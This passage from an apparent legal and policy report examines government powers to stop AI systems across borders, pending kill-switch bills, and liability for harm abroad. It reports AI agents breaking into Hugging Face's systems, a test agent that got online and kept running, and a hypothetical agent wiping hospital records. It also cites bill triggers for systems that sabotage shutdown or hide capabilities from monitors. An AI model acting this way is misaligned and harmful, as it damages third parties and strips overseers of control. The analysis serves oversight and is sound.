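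Real officials would not know these numbers. Nobody published an estimate of *p* for Fable 5, and anyone can justify any shutdown by imagining a large enough *L*. The formula also leaves out time. A government can reverse a shutdown but not a catastrophe, which is a good argument for stopping first and investigating afterwards, but the argument weakens as the shutdown goes on. If the $3 billion accrued evenly over 20 days, a two-day halt would cost $0.3 billion. A chance above 0.3% would then justify it, provided that two days were enough to find and fix the problem.

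### Making shutdowns less harmful

The June order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic could carry it out only by cutting off everyone. Its narrow scope might have made it look like the least disruptive measure, which is what Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to choose. Officials should therefore ask whoever holds the switch what the switch can do before they write the order. A temporary filter on requests to find or fix flaws in code would have annoyed many programmers, but people using Fable 5 for other work could have carried on.

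Organisations that depend on a model can prepare a fallback. Security executives quoted in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* recommend listing every process that uses a model and arranging an alternative for the important ones. They sell security products, but the advice is sound. Dong-Ilbo's *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) adds that South Korea should avoid depending on one country as well as on one company, since a single order from Washington could affect several American providers. The fallback needn't be as capable as the model it replaces. A much smaller model might sort referral letters well enough for a few weeks, if the hospital has already tested it.

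Advance notice would give hospitals time to switch over. Even when an emergency rules out notice, the government ordering the shutdown could tell other governments as soon as the order takes effect, so they don't have to learn of it from a company's blog.

Review would help correct wrongful shutdowns. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", and Birchall notes that foreign businesses had no way to appeal. If such orders expired after a few days unless officials renewed them with evidence, governments could still respond quickly. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. Governments could use such a scale to decide when to act, but they should check the scores themselves, because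 the companies have an interest in low ones.

Rules for restarting a system are the least developed part of shutdown governance. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found none that fully set out when a system may resume. In June, officials and Anthropic settled the terms between themselves, and American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. A rule based on need would restore access first to hospitals and cyber-defenders, whichever country they were in.

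## Who can order a stop across borders?

In June, the US government could cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide because the company that ran it was American. In the hospital case, country D has no such power over anyone who can stop the agent. D can make it a crime to disable its hospitals from abroad, but its police cannot enter a data centre in country C and turn off the machines.

### Making rules and enforcing them

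International law separates a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state may make rules about some conduct abroad, for example when its own companies are involved or when the conduct does harm on its territory. But it normally needs another state's consent to enforce those rules on that state's territory, by arresting people, seizing their property or searching their computers.

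The *Lotus* case of 1927 involved both powers. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when he reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could prosecute him. It also said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, so Turkey could not have sent police to arrest him in France.

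Governments often get round this limit by putting pressure on a foreign company through whatever it has within their reach, such as an office, a bank account or paying customers. They can also order a company at home to act on its machines abroad. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give US investigators emails that it stored in Ireland. The dispute reached the Supreme Court before Congress settled it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to hand over data they control wherever they keep it. A stop order could similarly require the developer in A to turn off its servers in ten countries, without any official leaving A.

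Courts disagree about whether one country's order can apply worldwide. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove certain search results worldwide, and a federal court in California then blocked its enforcement in the United States. In 2024 an Australian judge refused to extend an order requiring X to hide a video of a stabbing from all users worldwide. X had already blocked the video in Australia. People in other countries may have a right to watch a video that Australia bans, but it is harder to see who has a right to keep an agent running while it disables hospitals. An order to stop one such agent should therefore meet less resistance abroad than an order to withdraw a whole model.

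### Removing a model from one market

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the service continued in other countries, and people could still download the model's published weights, even in Italy.

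A ban of this kind limits who can use a model inside a country but does little about an agent that attacks from outside. If D banned the developer's model, the hospitals would still lose their records, because the customer who runs the agent is in B and the machines are in C. A ban might put commercial pressure on the developer if D is a large market, but that takes time.

The developer's home government has by far the most power over a hosted model, since it can order the company to cut off access for all users. No government has comparable power over a model with published weights.

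### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US statute specifically empowers an official to order an AI model stopped. The June order used export controls, and Perez notes that OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order signed a week before the Fable 5 order recognised the risks of AI agents but did not specify who may halt one.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would create a power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI systems whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to stay able to stop the model producing output,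 cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, provided that the step is proportionate. The Secretary must first determine that one of four things has happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
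- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second of these requires serious harm, so officials could often act before anyone is hurt. But none of them covers the fear behind the June order, that foreign military users might misuse a model that had not acted on its own.

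The incident that prompted the bill may not be covered either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could argue that this was structured testing. The government could reply that a test on the open internet is no longer a test. The bill gives that reply some support, because it defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. A court might have to settle the dispute during an emergency. Congress could avoid this by saying that the exemption ends when a system reaches anyone outside the test.

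The Medicare breach fits better, because the agent was doing ordinary research. If the bill had been law and had covered the agent's model, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the breach to the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, so the department would have heard by 27 August, two weeks before Australia did. The bill would not have required the department to tell Australia.

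After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit or inspection. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

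Foreign hospitals and governments that lost access to the model would have no right of appeal under the bill. An order would also have no expiry date, the same weakness as the June order.

The bill does not limit its coverage to American companies. But US courts usually presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, and the bill has no clause like the CLOUD Act's on data held abroad. Its only provision on conduct abroad lets the department investigate outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". An American developer would probably have to stop its servers in other countries, since the order is addressed to the company, but a foreign developer with no American assets could ignore the order.

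Lieu accepts that the bill as written does not affect open-weight models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), he calls them a difficult problem because people can take the published model and change it however they want. The department could update the bill's definitions every year, and would have to consider how companies make their weights available. It could therefore extend the duties to more developers, but not to copies that other people already have.

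### The other American proposals

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a more carefully limited power in the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a risk that the model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident involving weapons, serious misconduct without human oversight, or escape from control.

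A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary, not the developer, would have to prove the case at a hearing. The bill also covers internal use, so it would apply to an unreleased research model like the one in the July attack.

This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. It might not have prevented the June order, though, because officials could have said foreign military misuse was a separate ground for it.

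The bill covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foreign company selling to Americans would appear to be covered. Orders apply to the developer, so they could affect its foreign servers only through the company, and they would not affect other people's copies of published weights.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based. Companies would decide when to use it, and no official could order them to, so the bill would be of little use to D. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and that Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to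 build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection is reasonable against an open-ended mandate but weaker against the House bills, which cover only very expensive models.

None of these bills is law. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects bipartisan interest but thinks divided government makes the timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

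In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to halt training and shut down every copy they controlled. The requirement deliberately excluded copies controlled by others. Unlike most proposals, which address only developers, the bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models.

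In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order meant to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, one of the recent proposals cited by Feldgoise and colleagues. A governor's order directs state agencies, so it cannot by itself make a foreign developer or data centre shut down a system, nor can it recall published model weights.

### Europe, South Korea and Britain

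Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure or hiring, to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system when they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article gives regulators their own means of stopping a system. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, the National Law Review reported in July.

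Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models and gives the European Commission its strongest power, which is to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

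The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in the EU. But the Commission's power concerns the EU market, so a developer could comply by withdrawing from that market and continue everywhere else. Article 93 does not let the Commission order a foreign data centre to shut down. The Commission could ask a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model.

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of AI services from outside. In outline, a government ministry may request one to prevent urgent danger to life or limb, and the provider must comply unless it has a good reason not to. This is closer to most people's idea of a government kill switch than anything in the EU Act. The Framework Act appears to have no express rule for companies abroad. Korea's newer AI Basic Act does cover conduct abroad that affects Korean users,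 and it requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative whom officials can contact.

The British government rejected an amendment on AI shutdown powers. In an emergency, ministers would have to rely on general powers such as those in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which let them make temporary regulations but were not written with foreign AI developers in mind.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Foreign developer | Foreign data centre | Published weights |
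|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In House committee | Possibly, if it has US assets or customers | Only through a covered company | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Sponsor rewriting it | Yes, if it does business in the US | Only through the developer | Developer's own use and release only |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fast-track request blocked | If it sells in the US, but officials cannot order a stop | No power to order a stop | No power to order a stop |
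| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Probably, if it did business in California | Mainly through the developer | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | No | Further distribution only |
| South Korea's shutdown provision | In force | Unclear | Unclear | No practical means |

Perez surveyed many more laws, with 40 instruments covering the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding duties about stopping, and none of the 40 fully set out how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or how to restart a system. The instruments are not a random sample of the world's laws, so the proportion with binding duties means little, but it is striking that none was complete.

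The American bills would fill some of these gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act covers preserving evidence, and the FRONTIER Act covers the conditions for resuming after a stop. Neither sets out how to coordinate a stop with another government. Perez also proposes an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. That would be valuable in the hospital case, because a data centre's operator can turn off machines before anyone knows which developer's model the agent is using.

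### What country D can do

D can give binding orders to people on its own territory. Without permission from abroad, it can tell the hospitals to disconnect from the internet and its network operators to block traffic from the data centre in C. However, the agent may return from another address, and blocking a whole data centre could cut off other services that people in D use.

D can also order the developer in A to stop serving the agent if the developer has an office, money or customers in D. The customer in B and the data centre in C do no business in D, so they could ignore an order from it.

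D has to ask everyone else for help. It should start with the data centre in C, because its technicians can see that the connections come from there. The centre's owner may well cooperate, since hosting contracts usually forbid attacks on other computers. If the owner refuses, D must ask C's government to compel it, which C can do only if its own law allows it. Formal requests for legal help between governments often take months, so D would have to telephone and rely on goodwill.

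The data centre's records should identify the customer in B, who can revoke the agent's credentials and knows which model it uses. D can then approach the developer in A. It makes sense for D to contact B and A as soon as it has the names of the customer and developer, without waiting for C to act.

If A were the United States and the AI Kill Switch Act were in force, the attack could count as a loss-of-control scenario. The bill mentions a system that disobeys its operator where critical infrastructure is involved, and does not say that the infrastructure must be American. The Secretary "may" then order a stop but would not have to, even if D wanted one. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could report incidents directly to the Commerce Department, so the hospitals might be able to report the attack themselves. Officials would have to review a developer's report, but could choose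 whether to review one from the public.

If A were an EU country, D's problem would be that the Commission can require safety measures only after an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk "at Union level". Harm to four hospitals outside the EU would not obviously qualify unless the same model also threatened people in Europe.

D's best argument is therefore often that the agent could attack A next. A country with a small market and few diplomats would still be in a weak position if A didn't agree.

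### May D disable the system itself?

Suppose the data centre's operator in C does not respond, and D's cyber agency finds a way into the rented machines. The agency could delete the agent's program in minutes. D's officials would probably count as intruders under C's criminal law, and whether they had also broken international law would depend partly on which interpretation of that law one accepted.

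States agree that sovereignty applies to computers on their territory but disagree about what it forbids. France said in 2019 that a cyberattack by another state on French systems breaches its sovereignty. The African Union's 2024 common position treats any unauthorised access by a state to computers in another as unlawful. Germany would not count negligible effects as a breach. Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations and instead applies the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. A state that deleted one rogue agent from a computer in another country would probably be acting lawfully on the British view but unlawfully on the African Union's.

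If D's action is unlawful, D needs an excuse. International law recognises two that might apply. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for both in its 2001 articles on state responsibility.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. D would have to meet these conditions:

- C itself must have breached an obligation to D. A private customer's use of machines in C is not automatically C's breach.
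- D must aim to bring C back into compliance, and must stop when C complies.
- The response must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible as far as possible.
- D must normally call on C to comply first, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent measures to protect its rights.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. C might have breached a duty if it knew about the agent and did nothing, but states disagree about whether that duty is binding for cyber operations. If A was the state at fault, D could not use A's breach to justify interfering with machines in C. States also disagree about whether notice is required, and Britain says it is not always. Help from allies is disputed too, and would matter a great deal to a country without a capable cyber agency. Estonia believes that other states may join in countermeasures on a victim's behalf,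 but France has rejected this.

D can plead necessity even if C has done nothing wrong. D must show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that the act did not seriously harm an essential interest of C or of the international community. D cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the situation. According to the commission's commentary, the contribution must be substantial, so a hospital's failure to install a security update would probably not rule out the plea. D might still have to compensate C or the data centre for damage.

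In 1967, after salvage attempts failed, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker aground on the high seas off Cornwall, to burn its remaining oil. No state protested. The International Law Commission cites the case as an example of necessity, but Britain was not acting on another state's territory. The International Court of Justice was stricter in 1997, when it rejected Hungary's plea that environmental danger justified abandoning a dam project with Czechoslovakia. It found the danger too uncertain and said Hungary had other ways to respond.

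D's plea would probably fail for the same reason if the hospitals could stop further damage by disconnecting. The plea would be much stronger if an agent was keeping a whole city's water supply shut down and nobody in C could be reached for hours. Germany accepts that necessity can justify a response to a cyber operation even before anyone has established who is behind it, which would help in the first hours of an AI incident. But other governments may not agree, and D wouldn't learn whether its plea had succeeded until long after it acted.

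D's intrusion would carry practical risks too. The machines may also hold other customers' data, and deleting the program could destroy the evidence of who ran it. C's technicians might take the intrusion for a hostile attack. If the agent has a copy elsewhere, D will have taken these risks only to interrupt it briefly.

A state can sometimes stop software abroad while acting mainly at home. In 2019 French police took control of a server in France that directed a worm called Retadup, and used it to make the worm delete itself from more than 850,000 computers, most of them in Latin America. No country seems to have protested significantly. In 2024 French authorities and the security company Sekoia were more cautious with another worm, PlugX. They had a command that could remove it from infected computers, but they offered it to other countries so that each could decide whether to allow its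 use on its territory.

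## Which companies are liable for harm abroad?

Even if country D cannot stop the agent in time, its hospitals can seek compensation. Suppose they spend $30 million restoring their records, and a patient dies because an ambulance had to go to a more distant hospital. The hospitals and the patient's family would both have claims, but the law would help the family much more.

Claims against companies for harm abroad fall mainly under tort law, which covers wrongs even when the parties have no contract with each other. The general rules are mostly settled, but how they apply to an AI agent that attacked without instructions is mostly open to argument, because courts have decided almost no such cases.

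### Whom to sue, and in which court

The customer in B is the most obvious defendant because it gave the agent its task and its access, but it may be too small to pay $30 million. The developer in A could probably pay, and the owner of the data centre in C might be able to, though it may have done nothing wrong. Claimants can often sue several companies together, which is sensible here because each will blame the others.

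The hospitals would probably prefer to sue at home, and many countries' courts accept claims over harm suffered on their territory. In 1976 the European Court of Justice held that a Dutch plant nursery could sue a French mine in the Netherlands, where salt the mine had discharged into the Rhine was damaging the nursery's plants. US courts are stricter. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that a worker could not sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey, where its machine had injured his hand, because the company had not aimed its business at that state. If D had a similar rule, its courts might not hear a claim against a developer with no customers there.

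A developer with many users in D would find it harder to avoid the courts there. In November 2026, Ontario's Court of Appeal let Canadian news publishers pursue a copyright claim against OpenAI in Ontario, although OpenAI had argued that the claim belonged in a US court, according to Head Topics' *Ontario Court of Appeal allows Canadian publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The other option is to sue where the company is based. British Columbia did this when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco for failing to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in the province. A company's home courts have power over it, but a US judge may still send the case to another country whose courts are better placed to hear it. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' claims to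 India. The Indian government settled them for $470 million in 1989.

If the developer is American, a US statute lets a litigant in D ask a federal court to order the developer to hand over evidence. This could include logs of what the agent did, which might decide the case, but the judge can refuse or narrow the request.

### Which country's law applies

A court may apply another country's law. Courts in the EU generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, which would be D's. For defective products, they look first to the law of the victim's home country, if the product was sold there. Each US state has its own approach, and many weigh where the injury and the conduct took place, along with each state's interests. A judge in California might therefore apply D's law to a Californian company.

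The choice of court and law can decide how much a victim receives. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, points out that standards of compensation and the capacity of courts vary widely between countries, so two people injured by the same agent might receive very different sums. Choosing a court and a law is difficult even in small cases. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He dropped the idea, but if he had sued, his lawyers would have had to establish which court could hear the claim and which law applied before they could address the false statement.

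### Negligence when nobody predicted the act

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The harm must also have been foreseeable. It is normally enough that a reasonable company would have foreseen harm of that general kind, even if not the exact attack.

An agent's surprising behaviour is therefore a weaker excuse than it sounds. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He also notes that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). After the incidents of 2026, developers and deployers would struggle to claim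 they had never imagined an agent breaking into someone else's computer.

Reasonable care is easier to argue about. TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn't disappear*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, suggests that a "misconfiguration" may be evidence of negligence. If the customer in B gave an agent the power to delete files when it only needed to maintain networks, a court will ask the customer to explain that decision.

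The hospitals face a separate obstacle, because in many legal systems negligence claimants cannot recover purely financial loss unless they have also suffered injury or physical damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. The hospitals could argue that wiping their records damaged their property, but courts disagree about whether data is property. The family would not face this obstacle, because negligence law plainly covers death.

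### Hacking laws and California's AB 316

Hacking laws protect data more directly. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue over unauthorised access, and can cover computers abroad whose use affects American commerce. But it requires intent. A criminal who sends an agent to wipe hospital records clearly has that intent, unlike a customer who wanted its networks maintained. Experts consulted by Newman (2026), in *The OpenAI and Anthropic AI Hacking Sprees*, thought this requirement made such laws a poor fit for AI agents. The act also expressly rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

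California's hacking law covers anyone who "knowingly" causes a computer to be accessed without permission. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in September 2026, in a case that tests how broadly that word applies. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access to Hugging Face's computers with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", meaning that they deliberately avoided the truth. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June support the allegation, but if managers misread the warnings, they may only have been careless.

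LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

AB 316 does not make a company automatically liable, because the claimant must still prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. The defendant can also dispute that its AI caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and can blame someone else. AB 316 does not clearly cover the data centre in C, which only supplied the machines. It would not apply at all if the court used D's law.

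The defence that an AI acted alone would probably fail in other places too, because an AI system is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The developer's better argument is that nobody had the intent that a hacking law requires. Australia may rule out that argument. Its home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wants to prevent anyone from arguing that they "did not know the computer was loaded", HeadTopics reports. Under the kind of offence that Australia is considering, a company would typically be guilty unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the misconduct, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent.

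### Strict liability for defective products

Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm caused by its defective product, however careful the company was. US courts recognise defects in a product's manufacture, design and warnings, but they have not resolved whether an AI model is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but the parties settled before trial.

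More cases are pending. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life, have sued OpenAI for negligence and for strict liability over ChatGPT's design. Florida sued in June on ten counts, including similar claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These cases concern what a chatbot tells its users, but a ruling that software is a product would also help people harmed by an AI agent.

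The EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, expressly treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. Member states had to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

The directive helps victims who have no access to the company's records. If a victim's claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

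If the maker is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable as well, so a victim can sue one of them instead. An American developer that serves Europeans directly over the internet may have no importer. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, who might count as an authorised representative for this purpose, but no court has yet decided this.

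If D is in the EU and the model is on sale there, the family could have a good claim. The hospitals would have none, because only individuals can claim under the directive. Individuals can't claim for property used only for professional purposes or for data used professionally. The developer could defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. A hosted model stays under the developer's control, so this defence gets weaker as more incidents become public.

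Unreleased models are another gap, because product liability generally applies to things that companies put on the market. A developer testing its own unreleased agents in California would therefore probably fall outside the directive, even if those agents disabled a hospital in Paris. The models behind the attack on Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have made it easier for the hospitals to prove negligence. It covered claims by organisations as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospitals would therefore have to rely on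 national negligence law.

### When a missing kill switch is a defect

No court has ruled that an AI system was defective because it lacked a kill switch. In the United States, a claimant would normally argue that a reasonable alternative design with a switch would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. But in some California cases, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

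A developer could be held liable for lacking a reliable kill switch even if its competitors also had none. In 1932, a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

OpenAI's Control Room shutdown system helps show that such designs are possible. US federal courts do not let a claimant prove a defect by citing an improvement the same company made after the harm, because that would discourage improvements. But the claimant could cite Control Room against another developer.

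The claimant would also have to show that a switch would have made a difference. Suppose the agent wipes a different hospital's records each hour, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 a.m. The developer receives a clear alert at 2.30 a.m. but has no way to cut off a single customer, and takes until 5 a.m. to build one. A working switch would have saved the records of the hospitals hit at 3 and 4 a.m. The other two hospitals would need to prove a different fault, such as the customer giving the agent too much access.

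A company can end up paying for a missing safeguard even when a criminal does the damage. In December 2025 the California Department of Justice announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia over cars that were too easy to steal. The companies agreed to install a free security update and to compensate some owners whose cars thieves had damaged. Because this was a settlement, it sets no precedent for other cases.

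A legal duty to install a switch would make these claims much easier to prove. Once the AI Act's stop-button requirement takes effect, a high-risk product without one would break a mandatory safety rule, and a European court could presume it defective. In the United States, courts often treat a breach of a safety law as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so a law like the AI Kill Switch Act could help plaintiffs even if officials never used it.

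This reasoning is hard to apply to published weights, because no design lets the developer switch off other people's copies. The claimant would have to argue that publishing the model at all was unreasonable, and US courts are reluctant to condemn a whole category of product.

### When failing to use a switch is negligent

If a company has a switch, the question is whether a reasonable company would have used it. The American judge Learned Hand gave a rule of thumb in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A precaution is required if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

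*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose pausing a test would cost a developer $100,000, and letting it run carries a 1% chance of $30 million in damage. The expected loss from continuing is $300,000, so continuing is negligent. Withdrawing the model worldwide might cost billions, which the same risk would not justify. A court is therefore much more likely to fault a company for failing to stop one run or account than for failing to shut down an entire service.

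The September episode in which an OpenAI agent got online shows how a claimant might use this reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the agent had damaged someone's systems in those two hours, the victim would have had a strong argument that OpenAI knew of the problem and could easily have ended it.

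OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let misbehaving agents continue looks bad for the same reason, although staff knew less then than readers do now. Judges are supposed to assess a decision on what people knew or should have known when they made it. It would also be hard to link that run to the later attack on Hugging Face, because different runs carried out the attack.

The owner of the data centre in C is less likely to be liable until somebody warns it. EU law protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material its customers store until the company knows about it, and does not require the company to monitor everything. It is unclear whether that protection covers damage done by a running program. But if D's hospitals telephoned with the machine's address and good evidence of the attack, and the owner did nothing for a day, the hospitals would have a much stronger claim for the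 damage done after the call.

### When a shutdown creates liability

A wrongful shutdown can be expensive for the provider too. Customers would normally sue for breach of contract, but many contracts let the provider suspend the service for security reasons or to obey the law. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was obeying a government order, which would be a good defence almost anywhere.

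A company that voluntarily shuts down a service after a false alarm is in a weaker position. It might owe its customers compensation if its contract did not allow the shutdown. If an abrupt shutdown injured a patient, the family might also claim that the company was negligent in not warning hospitals that it knew relied on the model.

People abroad probably could not recover damages from the US government for a mistaken order. The statute that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and claims based on many policy decisions. A foreign victim of a wrongful shutdown may therefore be able to sue only the company, if anyone.

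A company may delay stopping a harmful AI system to get legal advice, because it could be sued by customers who lose the service or by other people harmed if the system keeps running. Legislators could reduce this delay by protecting companies from lawsuits when they stop a system in good faith and on reasonable evidence. The protection should cover only narrow and temporary stops, or it would also cover companies that cut off customers for commercial reasons.

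### How responsibility divides among the companies

| Company | Main ground for a claim | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weak safeguards, a missing stop, or ignored alerts | The customer gave the agent too much access |
| Deployer | Excessive permissions or poor supervision | Only the developer could have known that the model might do this |
| Infrastructure operator | Leaving the machines on after a credible warning | It did not know what its customer was running |
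| Publisher of open weights | Releasing a model that it knew to be dangerous | Others chose how to change the model and use it |

Several of these claims can succeed at once. Under the Product Liability Directive, each liable company owes the victim the full amount, and the companies then divide it among themselves. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out each company's share of the blame. Many American states have limited this rule, so a victim there may lose the share of a company that can't pay.

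Responsibility is least clear for models with published weights. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company is the natural defendant, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects a volunteer but may not protect a company that publishes a model to win customers for its other services. A company that builds an open model into its own product is liable for that product, including the model. A company that substantially changes a model outside the original developer's control counts as the manufacturer of the new version.

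The companies' contracts determine how they divide the cost of compensation among themselves. The developer's terms may require the customer in B to reimburse it for any claim, or limit what the customer can recover from it. These terms can't take away the rights of the hospitals or the family, who never agreed to them.

Such limits can greatly reduce what a customer recovers. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike for over $500 million after the faulty update of July 2024, and CrowdStrike argued that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In 2025, a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence, because a contractual limit may not protect a company that was extremely careless. A hospital in D that had no contract with the company would not face the limit, but it would have to overcome the rules on purely financial loss.

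### Insurance, and collecting from a company abroad

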